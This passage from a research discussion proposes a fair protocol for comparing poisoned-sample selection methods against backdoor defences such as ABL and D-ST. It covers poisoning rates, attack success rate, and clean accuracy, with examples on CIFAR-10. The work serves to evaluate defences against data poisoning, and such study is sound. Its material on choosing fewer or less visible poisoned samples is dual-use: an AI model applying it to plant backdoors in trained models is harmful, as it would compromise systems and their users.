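A fair test would change only the selector and keep the trigger, target class, candidate pool and victim's training settings fixed. It would compare random choice, FUS, LPS, RD, CBS and DFCS at equal poisoning rates, perhaps from 0.05% to 5%. It would use several poisoned sets per selector, because at low rates one unusual set could decide the result. A second comparison could use just enough poisoned samples for each selector to reach the same ASR without a defence. This would show whether an attacker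 gains more from fewer samples or from less visible ones.

For every combination, researchers should report the share of poisoned samples the defence finds, the share of clean samples it flags, and the ASR and clean accuracy of the final model. A defence that finds a larger share of the poisoned samples can still leave a higher ASR. When 10% of the data is poisoned, ABL isolates at most a tenth of the poisoned samples, yet it lowered BadNets' ASR to 3.0%. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, the D-ST defence separated out 98.6% of the Blended samples in CIFAR-10, but the final model still had an ASR of 55.5%.

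The defence's settings also have to stay the same for every selector. Zhao and Wressnegger tried six values of γ for ABL and reported the best result. This favoured a competing defence, but a real defender doesn't know the ASR and so can't choose γ this way. Abad and colleagues recommend running each defence on clean data as well. For methods that always remove or unlearn a fixed share of the samples, this would show how much the defence harms the model when no samples are poisoned.
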